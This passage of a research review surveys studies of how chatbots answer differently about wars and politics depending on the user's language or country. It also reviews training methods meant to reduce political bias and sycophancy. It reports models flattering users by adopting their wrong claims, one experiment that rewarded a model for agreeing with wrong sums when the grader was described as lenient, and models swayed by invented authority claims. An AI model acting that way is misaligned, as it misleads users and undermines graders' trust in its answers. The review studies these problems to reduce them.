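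| Samokhodskyi | Answer seven questions about disinformation | Six chatbots | Accuracy and propaganda | Large for Alice, uncertain for DeepSeek |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Choose between two accounts in the prompt | Four, including GPT-4o mini | Choice of account | Small on average, uneven across languages |
| Kim and Kim | Judge four disputes | Four small models and GPT-4 | Country favoured, by human readers | Weaker than the model's origin |

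Differences in the task probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the studies by Steinert and Kazenwadel and by Alali and colleagues, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, where texts in different languages may describe the same events differently. Salnikov and colleagues put both countries' accounts in the prompt, so the model had the same arguments available in every language. Asking a model the same questions with and without those accounts could test this explanation.

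Averaging across models can also hide an effect of language. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compared models' strategic analysis in Turkish and English. Llama 4's analysis was more coercive in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was more cooperative, so an average of the two could suggest that language had no effect. These opposite shifts are also evidence against the idea that a given language slants every model the same way.

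### Persian answers that missed a war

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested consumer chatbots in March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. For ADL's *Lost in Translation*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same questions in English and Persian, ten times each, and collected 800 answers. (The ADL mentions eight questions, but 800 answers imply ten.)

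In English, Claude gave the start date of the war between the United States and Iran and the number of American dead. In Persian, it said in one answer to the same question that there was officially no direct war between the two countries. In another Persian answer, it described the war correctly. The ADL does not give the share of Persian answers that missed the war.

One plausible cause is that the assistants did not search the web. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none, which suggests that it rarely searched when answering in Persian, although it may have searched without citing anything. The ADL lost Claude's citations when it copied the answers, so nobody can check whether Claude searched before giving the answers that missed the war.

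This gap in knowledge could also change the conclusion. The ADL asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war. ChatGPT's English answers confirmed that Americans had died but disputed that they had died for Israel. One Persian answer began by calling the matter "not definitive".

Other differences are harder to attribute to search. When asked in English whether American behaviour toward Iran was "Jewlike", Gemini called the term antisemitic, but when asked in Persian, it mostly discussed strategy and national interests. The ADL notes that the Persian word is a common derogatory adjective, and says Persian training text probably contains fewer explanations of why it is offensive. This explanation is reasonable, but the ADL did not test it.

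The ADL's researchers wrote the questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind and knew which language each answer came from. A Gemini model translated the Persian answers, and a native speaker reviewed 20 randomly chosen answers and some key examples. The link counts are therefore stronger evidence than the judgments about tone.

### Asking from another country

A user's location could matter even if the language stays the same, because search engines often favour local pages. The evidence for this is weak. Ynetnews' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a test by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers. Whitebox sent ChatGPT the same prompts about Israel and Gaza from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. It found that answers received in Israel put more emphasis on security, those in the United States on international law, those in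 Turkey on the regional balance of power and those in Spain on human rights.

The Ynetnews article does not report how many prompts were used, how often each was repeated or how the answers were scored. It also doesn't measure how much answers vary within one country, so the differences between the four countries could be ordinary variation. The article attributes the differences to location and language together, so the test cannot show whether location had any effect. Whitebox, whose own business is closely related, concludes that influencing how AI systems present information is becoming more important.

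A sound test would send the same English question many times from new accounts in all four countries, with search on and off. If the answers differed between countries only when search was on, local search results would be the likely cause.

### Training text, search results or a guess about the user

Suppose an assistant gives more pro-Ukrainian answers in Ukrainian than in Russian. It may have learned from different training text in each language, found different articles, or guessed the user's nationality and tailored its answers to match. An experiment can separate these causes by holding the articles constant first, then the user's background.

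Bilingual speakers would first write several versions of each question in both languages and check that they mean the same thing. Differences between versions in one language give the noise floor. The researcher would then run three conditions and have the answers scored in English translation by people who did not know the original language. On a scale from −2 (sides with Russia) to +2 (sides with Ukraine), the results might look like this:

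| Condition | Ukrainian | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs its own search | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The researcher supplies the same articles | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Same articles, and the user claims to be from Uruguay | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Supplying the same articles reduces the gap by 0.3, so the researcher can attribute that much to search results. Giving every user the same background removes another 0.2, which probably came from the assistant guessing users' nationality. The last 0.3 could come from the training text or from a remaining difference in translation.

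Even with the Uruguayan background, the model could still treat someone who writes in Russian as sympathetic to Russia. Another test could keep the question and answer in English and add only a greeting in Russian or Ukrainian. If the greeting alone changed the stance, the model would probably be responding to who the user appears to be, since the question, the articles and the language of the answer would all be the same.

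The causes may also affect one another. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in three languages and found that giving the models political identities changed the differences between languages. The researcher should therefore test every combination of language, articles and user background instead of assuming that each has the same effect regardless of the others.

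Existing studies narrow the possible explanations in some cases. Different search results cannot explain the airstrike estimates, because GPT-3.5 answered without searching. They probably don't explain Chupilkin's scores either, because his requests contained only the statements and instructions. The story of the soldiers in the cave seems to come from Turkish training text rather than an attempt to please a Turkish user. Training text or a guess about the user could explain Chupilkin's scores. Stated nationality had only a tiny effect in Poli-Bias, which is some evidence against the guess, because an inferred nationality should matter even less. But that test used invented legal scenarios, not direct questions about a real war.

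To confirm that training text causes the gap between answers in Russian and Ukrainian, researchers would have to change the text. They could train two copies of a small model on the same collection, but leave one side's wartime coverage in Russian out of the second copy's training text, then ask both copies the same questions in both languages. If the gap were smaller in the second copy, the omitted coverage would have caused part of it.

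## Can training make answers steadier, and at what cost?

Developers can also train a model directly against the inconsistencies that these tests measure. Some recent methods reward a model for treating opposite sides alike, and others for changing its answer by the right amount. Most of the experiments used small open models, and none included questions about a war.

### Treating both sides alike

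GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this *covert political bias*, because a reader who sees only one answer may not notice a slant.

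To measure it, they chose 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and right of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan. They asked each model to say how good, bad, right or wrong each topic is, in five wordings, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 then scored the answers in two ways:

- *Sentiment consistency* compares the two answers in a pair for uneven framing, such as hedging the criticism of only one side.
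- *Helpfulness consistency* is the average helpfulness of all the answers, which the judge scores one at a time.

A model that hedged everything would do well only on the first measure, and one that wrote whatever slanted text the user wanted would do well only on the second. The second measure's name is misleading because a model that fully helps the left and always refuses the right scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps everyone.

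The training method, political consistency training, has four steps:

1. A language model picks about 500 topics with a clear left-right divide from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.
2. For half of the 1,000 training prompts, a language model writes one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety", along with matching requests for the other side. Helpful answers earn a reward, while refusals and heavy hedging lose points.
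3. The other half simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge places the trained model's answer on a scale between the two.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers that earned more reward more likely.

The reward in the third step multiplies a score for balance by a score for substance. For balance, a neutral answer earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. For substance, an answer earns 3 points if it reaches a real conclusion, 1 if it is noncommittal and 0 if it only lists facts. A balanced conclusion therefore earns 12, a slightly slanted conclusion 6 and a balanced but noncommittal answer 4. This should discourage the model from appearing neutral by avoiding a conclusion. Despite the method's name, the reward never compares two of the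 model's answers.

Training raised the sentiment consistency of Qwen3-14B, an open model, from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Three other judge models also ranked the trained model first on the average of the two measures, though one of them scored its sentiment consistency at only 45.2%. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which was not used in training, the model's score rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

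Instructions alone did less than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness rules from Anthropic's published system prompt, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because the rules require Claude to end one-sided pieces with opposing views, and the judge accepts at most a brief caveat.

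The method changes how a model treats different topics, but a model could score perfectly and still give different users, such as a Pole and a Serb, different accounts of the same war. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the left-wing and right-wing samples with flattering and contrarian ones to reduce sycophancy, but they have not tried it. Training on the one-sided requests rewards the model for explaining how bad something is without disputing the premise. This could make the model more susceptible to slanted premises, which already shifted answers in POLI-SHIFT.

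Training on questions about wars would be even harder. The topic filter removed regional conflicts that do not map onto the American left and right. To train a model on Ukraine, a developer would need a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian sample for each topic, and would give the highest reward to answers halfway between them. The instructions for writing samples forbid false claims, which offers some protection. But a pro-Russian account of the Bucha massacre could still obscure who did the killing, and the midpoint would then be vaguer than the evidence justifies. Phan and colleagues say that their method preserves consensus positions, but they report no test of this on settled facts.

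### Telling the model who is grading

A developer may know that its training data is slanted but have nothing better to use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the slant so that the model learns to associate the two. In deployment, the developer instead supplies a label for an ideal grader.

They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on answers to political prompts. Each answer was written from one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained the model with correct labels, with shuffled labels and with no labels. They then tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts with the label "UNBIASED", which never appeared in training.

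| Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Not trained on the slanted answers | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The shuffled labels added just as much text to the prompts but did not help, so the benefit came from labels that matched the slant. But the slanted data had lowered the model's even-handedness score by about 32 points, and correct labels recovered only 15 of them. The result therefore shows that the method limits the damage from biased training data, not that it can make a good model steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers from models that had learned from a closely related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Harris and colleagues rely only on the direction of the result.

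In a second experiment, researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for agreeing with users' wrong sums, using labels that stated how easily the grader could be fooled. When the label described a strict grader, the rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for the model trained without labels. The effect did not appear in three of the nine training runs.

The model with correct labels also followed its label more closely than the shuffled version did, whichever label it received. Anyone able to edit the label could therefore choose the slant of its answers, much as an edited system prompt changed Grok's answers overnight.

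### Rewarding the right amount of change

Neither of these methods teaches a model how much a new report about a missile strike should change its answer. Atwell and colleagues tried to teach this by using BASIL as a training signal. BASIL calculates the right answer from a model's own stated probabilities.

*BayesSFT* used the 600 cases in which the model's answer was already closest to the calculated one. It trained the model to give that same answer whether the prompt included no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. *BayesDPO* showed the model two possible answers and trained it to prefer the one closer to the calculation.

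They tried both methods on only one model, the smallest Llama. The table shows how far an opinion moved its answers, in the same log-odds units as before.

| Version of the model | Shift toward a third party | Further shift toward the user | Total | Total when asking five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

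BayesSFT nearly removed the extra weight the model gave to the user, but the model began to follow third parties instead. A user's opinion that would have moved a 60% answer to 83% before training would still move it to about 77% afterward. When the researchers asked each question five times, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before. BayesDPO looks better because it reduced the total shift under both ways of asking.

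Both methods also brought the model's answers significantly closer to the calculated ones when the prompt contained no opinion. This suggests that the model was not just ignoring evidence when it became less sycophantic.

The methods assume that a model's stated probabilities are a sensible guide to how it should update. They also use the same target answer whether or not the prompt includes an opinion, which treats every opinion as worthless evidence. That is reasonable for a stranger's hunch, but a weapons expert's view of some missile fragments should have some influence on the answer.

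### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian Truth Serum* is a scoring rule for surveys that have no answer key. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train models on true-or-false questions in which the user first states an opinion. The model answers each question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what share of people would say "true". The reward for one response is

$$r = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} - D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{x} \,\|\, y)$$

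Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of the 64 responses that gave the same answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share. The second term penalizes the distance between this response's own prediction $y$ and the actual shares $\bar{x}$.

If every response predicts an even split but 60% answer "false", the first term gives each "false" answer log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and each "true" answer about −0.22. Answers that copy the user are easy to predict, so they should rarely be more common than the group expected. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, honest answers score higher on average than copied ones.

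The proof treats the 64 responses as people who each have a private view, and it assumes that one response's view gives some information about the others'. It also assumes that a sycophantic response repeats the user's opinion, whatever its own view. That last assumption is doubtful if the user's remark changes how the model reasons about the question.

For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the share of answers that changed with the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. None of four other small models improved significantly on the same test under the ordinary prompt. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for longer, and the increase was significant for three of them. Training SmolLM3 on the correct answers worked at least as well, cutting the 23% to 1%, and used about one eightieth of the computing.

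It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions, which do not depend on the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full method, and the theory cannot explain that. When the researchers rewarded only the surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Its answers then did not change with the user, but its accuracy was close to 50%.

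The method needs no answer key, so it could in principle be applied to questions about a disputed missile strike. But Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. It also wouldn't reconcile a model's answers in Russian with its answers in Ukrainian, because the reward compares only responses to the same prompt.

### Does resisting users mean resisting evidence?

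The main objection to training for steadiness is that a model may learn to ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues tested this on factual questions in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). After a model answered, they either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a note with real evidence. A model should keep its correct answers in the first case and fix its mistakes in the second.

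They trained four small open models to resist the unsupported suggestions, using four sets of questions. This worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct itself when shown at least one of two forms of evidence (a reference note or the user's own claim). Some of these drops were only a point or two. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions, where giving in to pressure fell by 33 points and corrections fell by about 50.

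The trade-off is not inevitable, because the same model improved in both respects on questions about obscure people and things. Training for both goals at once also helped, but it improved both in only nine of the 16 combinations.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) report a similar drawback in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. Models that they fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27 to 47% of users' correct suggestions, compared with 65 to 80% for models trained with their own method, which works on the reasoning behind an answer. This is weaker evidence than Ma's because the user in this test named the right answer but gave no reason and added "I am not sure", which is little basis for a model to change its answer.

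The pattern also appears in much stronger models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 appeared far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of the users' suggestions against Sonnet's 78%, but it also adopted far fewer of the trustworthy sources' suggestions (27% against 98%).

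Measured in odds, a trustworthy source was about 1.4 times as persuasive as the user for Opus and about 14 times as persuasive for Sonnet. Sonnet was much easier to persuade, but it distinguished far more sharply between good and poor support. Counting only how often each model gave in to users would not show this distinction.

Differences between the two models' confidence could explain some of the gap. They cannot explain why models also followed trustworthy sources less when the researchers kept the model the same and added a system prompt warning only about users' opinions.

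One possible reason is that models treat a user's claim mainly as information. A user's false claim shifted their answers about as much when the prompt said only a private grader would see the answer, so there was no user to please. If the same process handles a user's hunch and a textbook, training models to discount the hunch will tend to make them discount the textbook too. Both teams also found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping internal components in open models. However, all of these questions had correct answers, and approval-seeking may play a larger part in questions about values.

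### The opposite risk

Sonnet's readiness to follow sources is not clearly a strength either. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the prompt's description of the sources was the only reason to trust them. Shapira and colleagues also found that most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the result came from the tool itself.

Someone asking about the missile strike could exploit this by writing "UN investigators have concluded that A fired it", even if no investigation took place. A model trained to update in proportion to the evidence would then become more confident that A fired the missile. That would be correct if the report were real, but none of the training methods described here teaches a model to check whether it is.

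Researchers have measured only some of the possible costs:

| Training method | Response to good evidence | Refusals | False balance on settled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political consistency training | Not tested | Fell from 4% to 0% | Not tested |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Not tested | Fell to 0.5% | Not tested |
| BayesSFT and BayesDPO | Improved by the model's own standard | Not tested | Not tested |
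| Bayesian Truth Serum | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ma and colleagues' training against pressure | Often got worse | Not tested | Not tested |

There is little evidence so far that steadier models refuse more, although political consistency training penalised refusals directly. The largest gap in the evidence concerns false balance, especially for a method that rewards the midpoint between two sides.

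A few prompts, given to a model before and after training, would be enough to test for these drawbacks in answers about a war. Users from A and B could ask about the missile strike with and without the news agency's report, and another user could ask for a "balanced" account of Srebrenica.
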